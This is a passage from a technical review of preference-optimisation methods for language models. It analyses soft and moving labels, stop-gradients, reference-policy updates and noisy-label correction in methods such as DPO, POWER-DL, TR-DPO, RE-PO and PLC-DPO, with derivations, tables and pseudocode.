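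The pseudocode instead moves every label after every policy update, which is hard to reconcile with these settings. The Zephyr base data contain about 61,000 pairs, or roughly 480 batches of 128 per epoch. At γ = 0.1, a label's original value carries less than 1 per cent of the weight after 44 updates. Most labels would therefore match p before training first used their pairs, and the policy would learn almost nothing from the cross-entropy on them. The program would also have to score all 61,000 pairs after every step.

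If the labels did move once per epoch, they stayed far from the values the theory relies on. In the Zephyr base setting, every label in the second epoch was between 0.9 and 1, even on pairs where the policy strongly disagreed with the annotator. Labels in this range soften the targets slightly more on doubtful pairs than on others, but they do not make the gradient vanish. The benchmark gains may therefore come from mild, pair-specific smoothing rather than the mechanism in Theorem 2. The Arena-Hard gain is smallest where the labels could move least, but the AlpacaEval gains do not follow this pattern.

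The scale β also changes the relative speed. The gradient of the loss with respect to the policy's log-probabilities is proportional to β, and the margin multiplies the resulting change by β again. Under plain gradient descent, κ is therefore proportional to β². Adam largely cancels the first factor, so κ is then closer to proportional to β. The chosen values of β were 10 and 20 for HelpSteer2 and 1 and 2 for Zephyr, so γ = 0.1 does not give the same relative speed in every row of the table.

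The labels are meant to preserve the initial model's abilities, and downstream tasks test this more directly. In the HelpSteer2 base setting, the model initially scored 37.1 per cent on the GSM8K mathematics problems. It scored 35.3 after POWER, 36.5 after POWER-DL and 23.4 after SimPO. The moving labels in POWER-DL recovered about two thirds of the small loss under POWER, but POWER had already avoided most of the loss seen under SimPO. Across the eight downstream tasks, the average was 56.1 for POWER and 56.3 for POWER-DL.

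### Moving the reference policy instead

Training can also change its own target by moving the reference policy. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) keep the labels hard and update the reference during training. They call the method TR-DPO, for "trust region", because the policy improves within a neighbourhood of each reference before the reference is updated.

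The reference can be updated in two ways. A soft update mixes the current policy's parameters into the reference's after every optimisation step, with a weight between 0 and 1. A hard update copies the whole policy into the reference after a fixed number of steps. A stop-gradient keeps the optimiser from training the reference directly.

Gorbatovski and colleagues aim to stop training from moving probability to responses that are neither chosen nor rejected in the data. During DPO, the probabilities of chosen and rejected responses often both fall, so other responses must become more probable. They suggest that this becomes hard to reverse because the loss flattens as the margin h grows. Part of the loss's curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), where p = σ(h), and this falls from 0.25 at h = 0 to 0.018 at h = 4. Resetting the reference returns h to zero and restores the curvature. It also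 returns the size of a hard label's gradient with respect to h to 0.5, so if results improved, we could not tell which of the two changes helped.

In a small synthetic problem run with 100 random seeds, DPO moved some probability to sequences outside the data. Both forms of TR-DPO reduced the probability of those sequences and raised the probability of the chosen ones. For the main comparisons on dialogue and summarisation, GPT-4 judged responses to 500 test prompts. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, soft weights of 0.5 to 0.6, from a tested range of 0.1 to 0.8, gave the clearest improvements over DPO. Hard updates every 512 steps, from tested intervals of 32 to 1,024, gave statistically significant improvements on both datasets.

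The same change also improved IPO and KTO, a loss based on how people weigh gains and losses. On Reddit summaries with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the reported win-rate improvements were 8.4 per cent for DPO, 14.3 per cent for IPO and 15 per cent for KTO. On general benchmarks with Llama 3, the respective gains were 9.5, 15.1 and 2.3 points. IPO's large gains are consistent with its fixed target for the margin, since each new reference lets the margin grow by that amount again.

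A moving reference weakens the penalty for leaving the original model, but so would a smaller β. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore compared policies at the same KL divergence from the original model. GPT-4, again the judge, scored the trust-region versions higher on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. So the original model may be a poor reference to use throughout training, even though POWER-DL is designed to keep the policy near it on poorly covered pairs.

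Moving the reference and moving the labels have opposite effects on the push. A moving label approaches p and weakens the push, whereas a hard reference update sends p back to one half and strengthens it. Combining them therefore changes what a stored label means. Let Δ be the increase in β[log π_ref(y₁ | x) − log π_ref(y₂ | x)] when the reference moves. The policy itself has not changed, but its margin drops:

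h_new = h_old − Δ

Suppose a pair has a stored label of 0.9 and the policy has reached h = 2.2, where the push is zero. A hard update resets h to zero and p to 0.5, so the same label now produces a push of 0.4 and raises the margin by another 2.2. After three such rounds, the margin relative to the original reference is 6.6, which corresponds to an implied preference of 0.999, so the label of 0.9 no longer limits the total change.

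The label update also goes wrong right after the reset, because p is one half on every pair, so a label that moves towards p loses information about the verdict without gaining any from the policy. With soft updates that use a mixing weight of 0.5 at every step, this problem lasts throughout training, because the reference trails the policy by about one step, which keeps h close to zero and p close to one half. A hard label then pushes the policy with almost constant strength, much like the unweighted loss that failed in Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation test. TR-DPO's results suggest that this is not always harmful in a run of ordinary length.

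A program that stores soft labels could convert them whenever the reference moves, by subtracting Δ from each label's log-odds:

q_new = σ(log[q/(1 − q)] − Δ)

In the example, 0.9 becomes 0.5 and the push stays at zero. A hard label stays at 1 because its log-odds are infinite. The conversion keeps each target fixed relative to the original reference, but removes the new push that TR-DPO gets from a reset. Without the conversion, the label describes how far the policy should move from the latest reference, so the total change depends on how many times the reference has moved. This choice does not arise for IDS and POWER-DL because neither measures its margin against a reference policy.

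## Whether gradients flow through the label

The results on label speed hold only if each label is held constant when computing the gradient. A label calculated from the policy's own p therefore needs a stop-gradient. Without one, the gradient has an extra term that reverses the direction of the update for some pairs.

The simplest label that depends on the policy is a weighted average of the recorded label y and the implied preference p:

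q = (1 − a)y + ap

The mixing weight a ranges from 0, where the label is the annotator's verdict, to 1, where it is p alone. A program can recalculate the label from this formula at every step, with or without a stop-gradient, or store a label for each pair and update it gradually, as IDS and POWER-DL do. These methods have similar formulas, but training with them produces different results.

### A fresh label with a stop-gradient

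With the label held constant, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the margin is p − q. Substituting the formula for q gives

p − q = p − (1 − a)y − ap = (1 − a)(p − y)

This is the derivative for the recorded label, multiplied by 1 − a. It is zero when p = y, as it would be without the mixing, so with a hard label there is still no finite margin at which the derivative is zero.

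When y = 1, the recomputed label stays above p however far p rises, even though it looks soft at any given moment. With a = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the label is 0.55. If it were fixed at that value, the margin would stop growing at about 0.2. But when p reaches 0.55, the recomputed label is 0.595, so the margin keeps growing.

Under plain gradient descent, setting a = 0.9 is the same as dividing the learning rate by ten. Under Adam this effect mostly disappears, because its running measure of gradient size also shrinks tenfold, so the step stays almost the same. A run with these softened labels should therefore end up close to a run with hard labels.

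The factor 1 − a matters if another part of training does not shrink with it. In POWER, for example, a = 0.9 would make the supervised term ten times larger relative to the preference term. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of each gradient, would also take effect less often. If a differed between pairs, the factor would also change how much each pair counts.

### What a missing stop-gradient adds

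Without the stop-gradient, the software also differentiates the loss through q. By the chain rule,

dℓ/dh = (p − q) + (∂ℓ/∂q)(dq/dh)

The loss is −q log σ(h) − (1 − q) log σ(−h), so its derivative with respect to q is log σ(−h) − log σ(h), which simplifies to −h. The label changes with the margin at the rate ap(1 − p). The full derivative is therefore

dℓ/dh = (1 − a)(p − y) − a·h·p(1 − p)

The extra term has the opposite sign to h, so gradient descent pushes the margin further from zero. The recorded label does not appear in this term.

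Substituting q into the loss shows where the term comes from. The loss splits into two parts:

ℓ = (1 − a) × (cross-entropy with the recorded label) + a × H(p)

Here H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of the implied preference, which measures its uncertainty. It is 0.69 at p = 1/2 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. Omitting the stop-gradient therefore also trains the policy to be certain about each pair, whichever response it favours. Researchers who train classifiers with few labels sometimes minimise entropy deliberately on the unlabelled examples, but here the effect is accidental and applies to examples that already have a label.

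The derivatives below are for a recorded label of 1 and a = 0.9. A negative value means gradient descent raises the margin.

| Margin h | Hard label | Fresh label, stop-gradient | Fresh label, no stop-gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.982 | −0.098 | −0.035 |
| −2 | −0.881 | −0.088 | +0.101 |
| −1 | −0.731 | −0.073 | +0.104 |
| 0 | −0.500 | −0.050 | −0.050 |
| 1 | −0.269 | −0.027 | −0.204 |
| 2 | −0.119 | −0.012 | −0.201 |
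| 4 | −0.018 | −0.002 | −0.065 |

At margins of 2 and 4, the softened label produces a larger gradient than the hard label. The ratio of the two gradients is (1 − a) + ahp, which exceeds 1 whenever hp exceeds 1. This happens once the margin h passes about 1.28, whatever the value of a, so soft labels introduced to limit overconfidence would increase it.

The same thing happens if the recorded label is soft. With y = 0.9 and a = 0.5, the margin should stop at 2.2, but the entropy term pushes it to about 3.8. The effect is worse for ties, where y = 0.5 and the margin should stay at zero. For any a above one half, any small movement away from zero grows. At a = 0.9 it grows until h is about 4.4 or −4.4, so the policy gives a 99 per cent probability that one response is better than the other, although the annotators rated them equal.

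### Pairs that end up trapped against their labels

For a recorded label of 1, the derivative factors into

dℓ/dh = −(1 − p)[(1 − a) + ahp]

When the square bracket is positive, the margin rises, as it should. The bracket is negative only if h is negative and ahp is larger in magnitude than 1 − a. Because p shrinks towards zero as h becomes very negative, the product hp never falls below about −0.278, which it reaches at h = −1.28. So the bracket can turn negative only if (1 − a)/a is below about 0.278, which requires a to be above about 0.78.

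Above that value of a, the derivative is zero at two negative margins, and the one nearer zero is a threshold. A pair above the threshold rises towards its label. A pair below it moves to the lower of the two margins and stays there, because the derivative pushes it back from either side.

| Mixing weight a | Threshold | Margin in the trap | Implied preference for the recorded winner |
|---|---|---|---|
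| 0.80 | −0.81 | −1.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | −0.25 | −3.38 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | −0.11 | −4.42 | 0.01 |

At a = 1 the threshold is zero and the trap has no floor, because the annotator's verdict has vanished from the loss.

In standard DPO every pair starts at h = 0, which is above the threshold for any a below 1, so a pair trained in isolation would never fall below it. But pairs share parameters, and at a = 0.9 the upward push on a pair at h = 0 is only 0.05. If training on other pairs lowers its margin to −0.25, its own gradient then lowers the margin further. With β = 0.1, reaching −0.25 takes only a small change in the policy, equivalent to changing each token's probability by a little over 1 per cent in one 200-token response.

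The pairs most at risk of being trapped on the wrong side of their label are those whose verdicts conflict with those on similar pairs. Some of these verdicts are annotation mistakes, and the policy benefits when the trapped margin keeps it from learning them. Others are correct judgements about an exception. The entropy term treats both alike because it depends only on which side of zero the margin has reached.

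Losses without a reference policy expose far more pairs to this problem, because their margins start at different values. With β = 2 and a target margin of 1, the earlier SimPO pair, whose recorded winner has the higher average log-probability by 0.2 per token, starts at h = −0.6. At a = 0.9 this is below the threshold, so training teaches the policy to disfavour a response that both it and the annotator preferred. A large β has a similar effect. At β = 10, one of the values chosen for POWER-DL, a pair starts below the threshold if the recorded winner's average log-probability is only 0.025 per token lower than the loser's.

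A trapped pair may still escape. At a = 0.9, the derivative pulling it down never exceeds about 0.12, so a group of similar pairs on the correct side of the threshold could move it back across. A hard update of the reference policy, as in TR-DPO, would also reset its margin to zero.

### Why a stored label stops the margin

The update rule for a stored label, q ← (1 − γ)q + γp, resembles the mixing formula, with the old label q in place of the verdict y. A fresh label is recomputed from the verdict at every step, always with weight 1 − a on the verdict, whereas each update to a stored label multiplies the verdict's weight by 1 − γ. The stored label lags behind p, and once they are equal, the margin stops changing at a finite value that depends on κ, the ratio of the policy's learning speed to the label's.

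The table gives the final margin for a single pair with a recorded label of 1, when training starts from either no preference or a moderate preference for the wrong response.

| Label | Starting from h = 0 | Starting from h = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | No limit | No limit |
| Fresh, stop-gradient, a = 0.9 | No limit | No limit |
| Fresh, no stop-gradient, a = 0.9 | No limit | −3.38 |
| Stored, stop-gradient, κ = 1 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
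| Stored, stop-gradient, κ = 10 | 1.63 | 1.24 |

A stored label with κ = 1 also leaves the second pair with a negative margin, but in this case the policy has moved towards the annotator's choice and then stopped. Without the stop-gradient, the policy moves away from that choice.

Storing the label is not enough by itself to produce a finite margin; the updates must also gradually remove the influence of the original label y. Suppose each update moved the stored label towards (1 − a)y + ap instead of towards p. Training could then stop only when q equals both p and this mixture, which requires p = y. For a hard label, that again means an infinite margin, and the lag would only slow its growth.

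Stored labels also need the stop-gradient. If a program updates the label, uses the new value in the loss, and lets gradients pass through it, the gradient gains an extra term, −γ·h·p(1 − p). This term is small, about 0.06 at h = 1 and γ = 0.3, but it doesn't disappear when the label reaches p. A pair that the moving label should hold near its starting preference would keep drifting away from one half. Rarely compared pairs would therefore lose their protection, which depends on the gradient falling to zero.

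### The three versions in code

In the pseudocode below, `cross_entropy(h, q)` is the loss for margin h and label q, and `i` identifies the preference pair.

```
# Every version begins with the same two lines
h = margin(policy, pair[i])
p = sigmoid(h)

# Fresh label with a stop-gradient
q = (1 - a) * y[i] + a * p.detach()
loss = cross_entropy(h, q)
update(policy, loss)

# Fresh label without a stop-gradient
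q = (1 - a) * y[i] + a * p
loss = cross_entropy(h, q)
update(policy, loss)

# Stored label with a stop-gradient
q = label[i]                        # starts at y[i]
loss = cross_entropy(h, q)
update(policy, loss)
label[i] = (1 - gamma) * q + gamma * p.detach()
```

The two fresh-label versions differ by one call. Checking the gradient of a single pair shows whether that call is missing, but the loss at the first step does not, because both versions compute exactly the same loss for the same policy. At h = −1, with y = 1 and a = 0.9, the derivative of the loss with respect to h should be −0.073. If it is +0.104, gradients are flowing through the label.

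Forgetting to detach the label is more likely to cause an error in PyTorch when the label is stored than when it is computed fresh at each step. The stored label remains linked to the calculations of an earlier step, which PyTorch normally discards after computing the gradient, so the next attempt to compute a gradient through that label usually raises an error. A fresh label has no link to an earlier step, so the faulty program runs without an error.

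The detachment must apply only to the label, because detaching h before it enters the loss would remove the preference gradient. Each stored label also needs to stay with its pair when the program shuffles the data. Checkpoints should include the labels, because otherwise a resumed run would start again from the annotators' hard verdicts with a policy that has already learned from them.

### What published methods do

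POWER-DL uses the stored version. The pseudocode in *Sail into the Headwind* updates the policy with a stop-gradient on the labels, then updates the labels.

It also uses the label to split POWER's supervised term between the two responses, with a share q going to the chosen response and 1 − q to the rejected one. The loss given earlier puts the whole term on the chosen response, so the two forms agree only when the label is 1. Once the label reaches p, the split term raises the log-probability of both responses in proportion to the policy's current preference. With η at 0.001 or below, the difference in any one step is small.

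Posterior methods estimate the probability that a recorded label is correct and use that estimate as the new label. For these the stop-gradient has a firmer justification. With a flip rate of ε, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the recorded winner really is better at

w = (1 − ε)p / [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

Using w as a label with a stop-gradient gives the push

p − w = −(1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) / [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

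This is the derivative of −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)], the negative log-probability of the annotator's recorded verdict. Training with the detached label therefore minimises the noise model's loss, even though that loss does not appear in the code.

Letting gradients flow through w breaks the match by adding −h·w(1 − w) to the derivative. With ε = 0.1 and h = −3, the derivative changes from −0.26 to +0.38. Detaching w always raises the margin, though slowly, because a verdict that is right nine times in ten is still evidence. Without detaching it, any pair whose margin h falls below about −1.85 has a margin that keeps falling without limit.

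*RE-PO* derives its updates from expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard algorithm for models with hidden variables. Here the hidden variables are the true preferences. EM first estimates them using the current parameters, then holds the estimates fixed while improving the parameters. An implementation that follows EM literally therefore needs a stop-gradient on the estimates.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses a looser form of posterior, giving each pair three weights for the possibilities that its label is correct, reversed or a tie. It computes these weights from the DPO margin, after subtracting a running average of recent margins and dividing by their spread. The weight for a correct label multiplies the ordinary DPO loss, the weight for a reversed label multiplies the DPO loss with the responses exchanged, and the weight for a tie multiplies log(1 + e^|h|).

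These three losses reduce to one soft label, q. The tie loss equals the reversed loss when the margin h is positive and the ordinary loss when h is negative. The push is therefore still p − q, where q is the weight for "correct" if h is positive and the sum of the weights for "correct" and "tie" if h is negative. PLC-DPO then mixes this loss with ordinary DPO, which amounts to averaging q with the recorded label of 1.

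For any label q that depends on the margin h, leaving out the stop-gradient adds −h·dq/dh to the loss gradient. If q rises with h, this extra term pushes the margin away from zero. In PLC-DPO, the weight for "correct" normally rises with the margin, so the policy could reduce its loss partly by changing its own labels. Cho and colleagues give this as their reason for detaching the weights.

Their algorithm applies a stop-gradient to the margin before calculating the weights, and again to the weights themselves. Either one would be enough, because the weights depend on the policy only through that margin. Removing just one of them would therefore make no difference in an experiment.

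Self-training methods usually avoid the problem in another way. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trains image-generating diffusion models rather than language models, and one option labels unjudged pairs using the policy's own margin. These labels are computed with the previous iteration's parameters, so the current parameters cannot alter them within the step. The method also rounds each prediction to 0 or 1. The derivative of the rounded value is zero almost everywhere, so no gradient could flow through it even if the labels came from the current parameters.

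Rounding p can bring back the trap even with a stop-gradient. Suppose the recorded label is 1 and the updated label is q = (1 − a)y + a·round(p), with a = 0.9. When p is below one half, q is 0.1 and the margin settles at −2.2. This happens once the margin h falls below 0, whereas with an unrounded label and no stop-gradient it must fall below −0.25. With rounding, the trap exists for any a above one half.

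A stop-gradient prevents the policy from changing its label within a step, but the policy at one step still determines the label at the next. Mixing the policy's own preference probability p into the label is harmless because it only makes the update smaller. A label more extreme than p, as a rounded label always is, strengthens the policy's existing preference even with a stop-gradient.

Pham and colleagues reduce this risk by dropping pairs whose prediction is close to one half. They can also calculate the label and the prediction from differently noised copies of the same images, so that an error on one copy is less likely to reinforce itself. This requires two more forward passes for each input, and they found training already effective without it.

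### Experiments that come close

A brief search found no experiment in preference optimisation that removes the stop-gradient from the labels and compares the results. Rashidinejad and Tian compare POWER with and without moving labels, and separately remove the supervised term. Cho and colleagues retrain PLC-DPO with parts removed and try 24 hyperparameter settings, but they always keep the stop-gradient. They justify it with the argument about convenient labels. The derivation above supports that argument but doesn't show how large the effect would be in a language model.

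The closest test by Cho and colleagues concerns labels that depend on the policy too early. PLC-DPO normally starts with a warm-up of ordinary DPO, then uses a confidence gate to limit the correction on pairs where none of the three weights clearly dominates. When Cho and colleagues removed both safeguards from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, its average win rate against DPO fell from 59.0 to 48.9 per cent. The labels were still detached, so a stop-gradient alone does not make early labels safe, which is consistent with DPO's uninformative starting point.

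The size of that drop is uncertain. Cho and colleagues averaged over the four test sets on which the full method showed the clearest trend, and one of these, Vicuna, has only 80 prompts. A reward model did most of the judging. The gate may also matter more than the warm-up. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing only the warm-up gave an average of 57.9 per cent over three test sets, compared with 58.3 per cent for the default. That difference is well within the variation they saw between random seeds.

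Self-training offers closer evidence about entropy minimisation, though still indirect. In Furuta and colleagues' experiment with self-preference labels, the push from geometric-averaged DPO is

(2p − 1)[1 − σ((2p − 1)h)]

Near h = 0, the geometric push and the entropy push, h·p(1 − p), are both approximately h/4. At h = 1 they are 0.18 and 0.20. They differ much only at larger margins, where the geometric push fades sooner (0.02 against 0.07 at h = 4). That experiment, which helped, was therefore very nearly entropy minimisation for pairs the policy is unsure about.

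A weak push towards certainty is therefore not always harmful. But the pairs in that experiment had no annotations, so the policy could not get stuck disagreeing with one. On annotated pairs, the entropy term competes with the annotation, which provides evidence that the policy does not otherwise have.

A direct test would require changing only one line of code. The most informative runs would use a = 0.7 and a = 0.9, each with and without the stop-gradient, because a trap exists only above a = 0.78. Without the stop-gradient, pairs with negative margins should collect near h = −3.4 at a = 0.9 but not at a = 0.7. Shared parameters would blur the cluster, so the experiment should also follow individual pairs to see how many cross back above zero. Comparing the quality of newly generated responses would then show whether the trapped pairs were mostly annotation mistakes or correct preferences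 that the policy failed to learn.

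## Using the policy to infer which labels are wrong

When a policy's implied preference p for the recorded winner is low, either the policy has not yet learned the preference or the annotator picked the wrong response. IDS and POWER-DL move the label towards p without estimating which explanation is more likely. Posterior methods estimate how likely each explanation is and train on the result.

### Weighing a verdict against the policy

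Let y₁ be the recorded winner, and suppose annotators record the wrong winner with probability ε. A verdict for y₁ can come about in two ways. Either y₁ is better and the annotator recorded it correctly, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or y₂ is better and the annotator made a mistake, which has probability ε(1 − p). Bayes' rule divides the first probability by the sum of the two, which gives the formula for w from the previous section:

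w = (1 − ε)p / [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

With ε = 0.1 and p = 0.2, the two probabilities are 0.18 and 0.08, so the label is 69 per cent likely to be right. If p is 0.05, they are 0.045 and 0.095, and the figure drops to 32 per cent. The rule is simpler in log-odds:

log[w/(1 − w)] = h + log[(1 − ε)/ε]

A verdict that is correct 90% of the time therefore adds 2.2 to the policy's margin, whatever the margin was before. The table compares the resulting push with that of a hard label, for ε = 0.1.

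| Implied preference p | Posterior label w | Posterior push, p − w | Hard-label push, p − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.988 | −0.088 | −0.100 |
| 0.50 | 0.900 | −0.400 | −0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.750 | −0.500 | −0.750 |
| 0.05 | 0.321 | −0.271 | −0.950 |
| 0.01 | 0.083 | −0.073 | −0.990 |

In standard DPO every pair starts at p = 0.5, so the first step with posterior labels is the same as in conservative DPO with the same ε, but later steps differ. With a hard label, the update grows as the policy disagrees more with the label, while with a posterior label it is largest at p = 0.25 and shrinks as p falls further.

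The pair's own gradient never changes sign, because w stays above p as long as ε is below one half. When w is below one half, the reversed pair's term has the larger weight in the loss, but the margin still rises because p is lower than w. *RE-PO* describes a low w as flipping the direction of optimisation towards the true preference, which is not true of this gradient. A posterior label corrects a mistake only if training on similar pairs outweighs the weakened push towards the wrong response.

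### RE-PO estimates the annotators too

The flip rate is usually unknown, and some annotators are more careful than others. RE-PO replaces 1 − ε in the formula for w with each annotator's reliability ρ, the probability that their verdict is correct. It jointly estimates the reliabilities and trains the policy by expectation-maximisation.

Each round computes w for every label, trains the policy on those values, and sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels. Averaging over the whole dataset after each policy update would be slow, so the practical version works on one batch at a time. Each reliability starts at 0.9 and moves a tenth of the way towards the batch average at each update.

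The reliabilities cannot improve until the policy has learned something. If p is one half for every pair, then w equals ρ for every label, and averaging the values of w returns the old ρ.

The paper's convergence theorem assumes but does not show that the policy has learned the true preference probabilities. If it has, and those probabilities are not all one half, repeated updates bring each reliability ρ to its true value from any start between 0 and 1. The proof shows that the log-likelihood of the verdicts is strictly concave in ρ, so it has only one maximum. Estimating the policy and the reliabilities together is also ambiguous, since replacing every p with 1 − p and every ρ with 1 − ρ leaves the likelihood of the verdicts unchanged. Only the starting point favours good annotators and a sound policy over bad annotators and a reversed policy.

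RE-PO also works with other preference losses. It defines the implied preference as σ(loss for the reversed pair − loss for the recorded pair), which equals p for DPO. The paper's IPO loss is (g − 1/(2β))², where g is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios to the reference, so the implied preference is σ(2g/β). Training on this with cross-entropy replaces IPO's squared loss and its finite target with RE-PO's version of DPO, at a scale of 2/β. Any gain over IPO therefore combines the effects of inferring labels and changing the loss.

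On AlpacaEval 2, RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate in all eight combinations of two models and four losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO, a reference-free loss that also raises the chosen response's probability). The gains ranged from 1.3 to 7.0 points, but fixed label smoothing did better than RE-PO in two of the eight. The largest gain was for DPO on Mistral-7B, which rose from 28.5 to 35.5 per cent with the best of the tested settings for the starting reliability and its update rate. The other settings scored between 30.1 and 33.4 per cent, so 2 to 5 points may be a fairer estimate of that gain.

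Those datasets do not identify annotators, so RE-PO fitted one reliability value for each dataset. MultiPref identifies the 227 people who labelled it, so RE-PO could fit a value for each person. On this dataset, RE-PO improved on DPO by 3.0 points with Mistral and 4.4 with Llama-3-8B, and the gains were similar with a different judge model. Most of the estimated reliabilities were close to 1, but some were much lower.

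### Keeping, reversing or neutralising a label

PLC-DPO can also reverse a label outright or treat the pair as a tie. Its three weights depend on z, the distance of the margin h from the running average, measured in units of the running spread. Three scores compete. With the settings that Cho and colleagues used for their main results, they are

- keep: c₁ + z/0.55
- reverse: c₂ − z/0.55
- tie: c₃ − |z|/1.15

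where the constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ set the starting preference among the three. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives the weights. Cho and colleagues describe these as signals for choosing a training action, not as calibrated probabilities, so "posterior" is a loose term here.

The warm-up takes up the first 7 per cent of training. At full strength, the confidence gate then gives the corrected loss this share of the total, and ordinary DPO the rest:

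G = 0.85 × [(largest weight − 1/3) / (2/3)]^0.8

If the three weights are equal, G is zero and the model trains on the pair as in DPO. If one weight is close to 1, G is close to 0.85.

Because z is relative, PLC-DPO can reverse a label that the policy agrees with. For example, if the average margin is 2, the spread is 1 and a pair has h = 1, then z is −1, even though the policy gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.73. Cho and colleagues don't include the starting constants in their published settings, but if these are equal, the reverse weight is 0.91 and G is 0.76. The label is then 0.26, and the push of +0.47 lowers the margin. A Bayesian posterior with ε = 0.1 would give the same pair a label of 0.96 and raise its margin. PLC-DPO in effect assumes that the dataset always contains a sizeable group of wrong labels, and that these are the ones with below-average margins.

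The measured weights fit this description. When the researchers corrupted 5 per cent of the labels, the average reverse weight over training was 0.265.

The gate also works against the tie option. With equal constants, the tie weight is highest at z = 0, where G is zero. This may be why ties contribute little in the ablations on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The full method's average win rate of 59.0 per cent fell to 57.6 without the tie option and to 51.6 without reversal. A version that only gave doubtful pairs less weight scored 53.4. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reversing labels, which RE-PO's push cannot do while an annotator's estimated reliability is above 50 per cent.

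### When a margin or a weight acts as a label

Two other methods leave the recorded label at 1 and change another part of the loss. The gradient p − q shows how similar the effect is to changing the label.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, give each pair its own target margin. Their method, γ-PO, raises the target on pairs where the policy already favours the recorded winner by a wide margin, and lowers it where the gap is small or negative. If h already includes SimPO's fixed target, changing that target by δ gives the loss −log σ(h − δ), whose gradient is σ(h − δ) − 1. Setting this equal to p − q gives the equivalent label:

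q = 1 + σ(h) − σ(h − δ)

At h = 0, lowering the target by 0.5 is the same as using a label of 0.88, and raising it by 0.5 is the same as using 1.12. A lower target therefore softens the label for that step and weakens the update. But the equivalent label rises back towards 1 as the margin grows, and with a fixed δ the gradient never reaches zero at any margin.

Sun and colleagues also present γ-PO as adaptive label smoothing, with more smoothing on ambiguous pairs. Their theorem equates the values of the two losses. For a pair with a positive reward gap, the resulting smoothing rate has the same sign as δ, so lowering the target (a negative δ) would mean negative smoothing, the opposite of what they intend. Training uses the gradients of the losses, and equating those instead gives positive smoothing when the target is lowered.

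A weight is simpler. With a stop-gradient, mixing p into a hard label only scales the gradient, so multiplying the loss by W has the same effect as using the label

q = p + W(1 − p)

A weight of one half therefore puts the label halfway between p and 1. This also works in reverse, so a posterior label can be rewritten as a weight. Substituting Bayes' formula gives

p − w = −[(1 − 2ε)/(1 − ε)] · w(1 − p)

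The factor in square brackets is the same for every pair (0.89 at ε = 0.1). Training on w as a soft label therefore gives the same updates, up to a constant factor, as multiplying the ordinary DPO loss by w, provided no gradient flows through w. If each annotator has a separate reliability, the factor differs between annotators and is zero for an annotator who is right half the time.

Weights can be learned instead of derived from a noise model. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, start from a pair with many verdicts, a share m of them for y₁. If verdicts for y₁ have weight g₁ and verdicts for y₂ have weight g₂, the margin settles at

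h = log[m/(1 − m)] + log(g₁/g₂)

Suppose the true preference for y₁ is 0.9 and annotators flip 20 per cent of verdicts at random. The recorded share of verdicts for y₁ is then 0.74, and weighting those verdicts 3.2 times as heavily as the others restores it to 0.9. If a pair has only one verdict, there is no opposing verdict to balance it, so training keeps pushing the preference towards that verdict at any fixed positive weight.

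Qu and colleagues prove that the ideal weights would recover the solution for clean data, then derive a formula for them under random flips. If flips are equally likely for both responses, the formula makes the recorded winner's weight proportional to w. In practice, a small neural network computes the weight from the margin h and the sum of the two implicit rewards.

The method, PACMR-DPO, trains that network by making a trial update of the policy and checking whether the updated policy's preferences stay the same when the prompt is reworded. It translates the prompt into Chinese and back, keeps the two responses unchanged, and penalises the policy if its preference on the new prompt differs from its preference on the original. The check excludes pairs on which the policy is less than 60 per cent sure. The weight network then learns to favour training pairs whose gradients reduce the penalty.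 Computing the network's gradient exactly would require differentiating through the trial update, so the program approximates it by shifting the policy's parameters slightly in two opposite directions and comparing the losses.

### Training on deliberately flipped labels

Researchers usually test these methods by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of pairs. Cho and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, on two preference datasets that start out fairly clean. The table gives a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average win rates over three benchmarks against a DPO model trained on the same data. ROPO, another robust method, alternates between noise-tolerant training and filtering out suspect pairs.

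| Method | Nectar, clean (%) | Nectar, 20% flipped | Nectar, 30% flipped | ORPO-mix, clean (%) | ORPO-mix, 20% flipped | ORPO-mix, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-PO | 46.0 | 49.4 | 55.1 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| γ-PO | 47.7 | 48.0 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| ROPO | 25.9 | 56.5 | 69.3 | 50.3 | 62.0 | 68.7 |
| PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 56.5 | 72.3 | 50.9 | 60.5 | 69.5 |

PLC-DPO matches DPO on clean data and outperforms it by a wide margin as the noise increases. ROPO performs about as well as PLC-DPO on noisy data but poorly on clean Nectar data.

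RE-PO's weak results may be partly due to the shared setting of β = 0.01. At this value, p falls to 0.2 only if the policy shifts the log-odds between the two responses by 139, equivalent to halving the probability of every token in a 200-token response. For smaller shifts, p stays near one half and w stays near 0.9, so RE-PO mostly just smooths every label equally. PLC-DPO divides margins by their own spread, so β matters much less. The comparison therefore supports PLC-DPO's way of reading the margin at a small β, but is weaker evidence of how RE-PO would perform with a β chosen for it.

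On the smaller Qwen model, PLC-DPO trained with 30 per cent of labels flipped won 61.9 per cent of comparisons against DPO trained on clean data on the Vicuna benchmark. But this benchmark is small and its scores are noisy. In a separate test with three random seeds, PLC-DPO's Vicuna score had a standard deviation of 7 points.

Qu and colleagues tested higher flip rates with Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-5.1 compared each method's responses to 800 prompts with those of DPO trained on the same flipped labels. A score of 1 means equal wins and losses, and a score of 2 means all wins.

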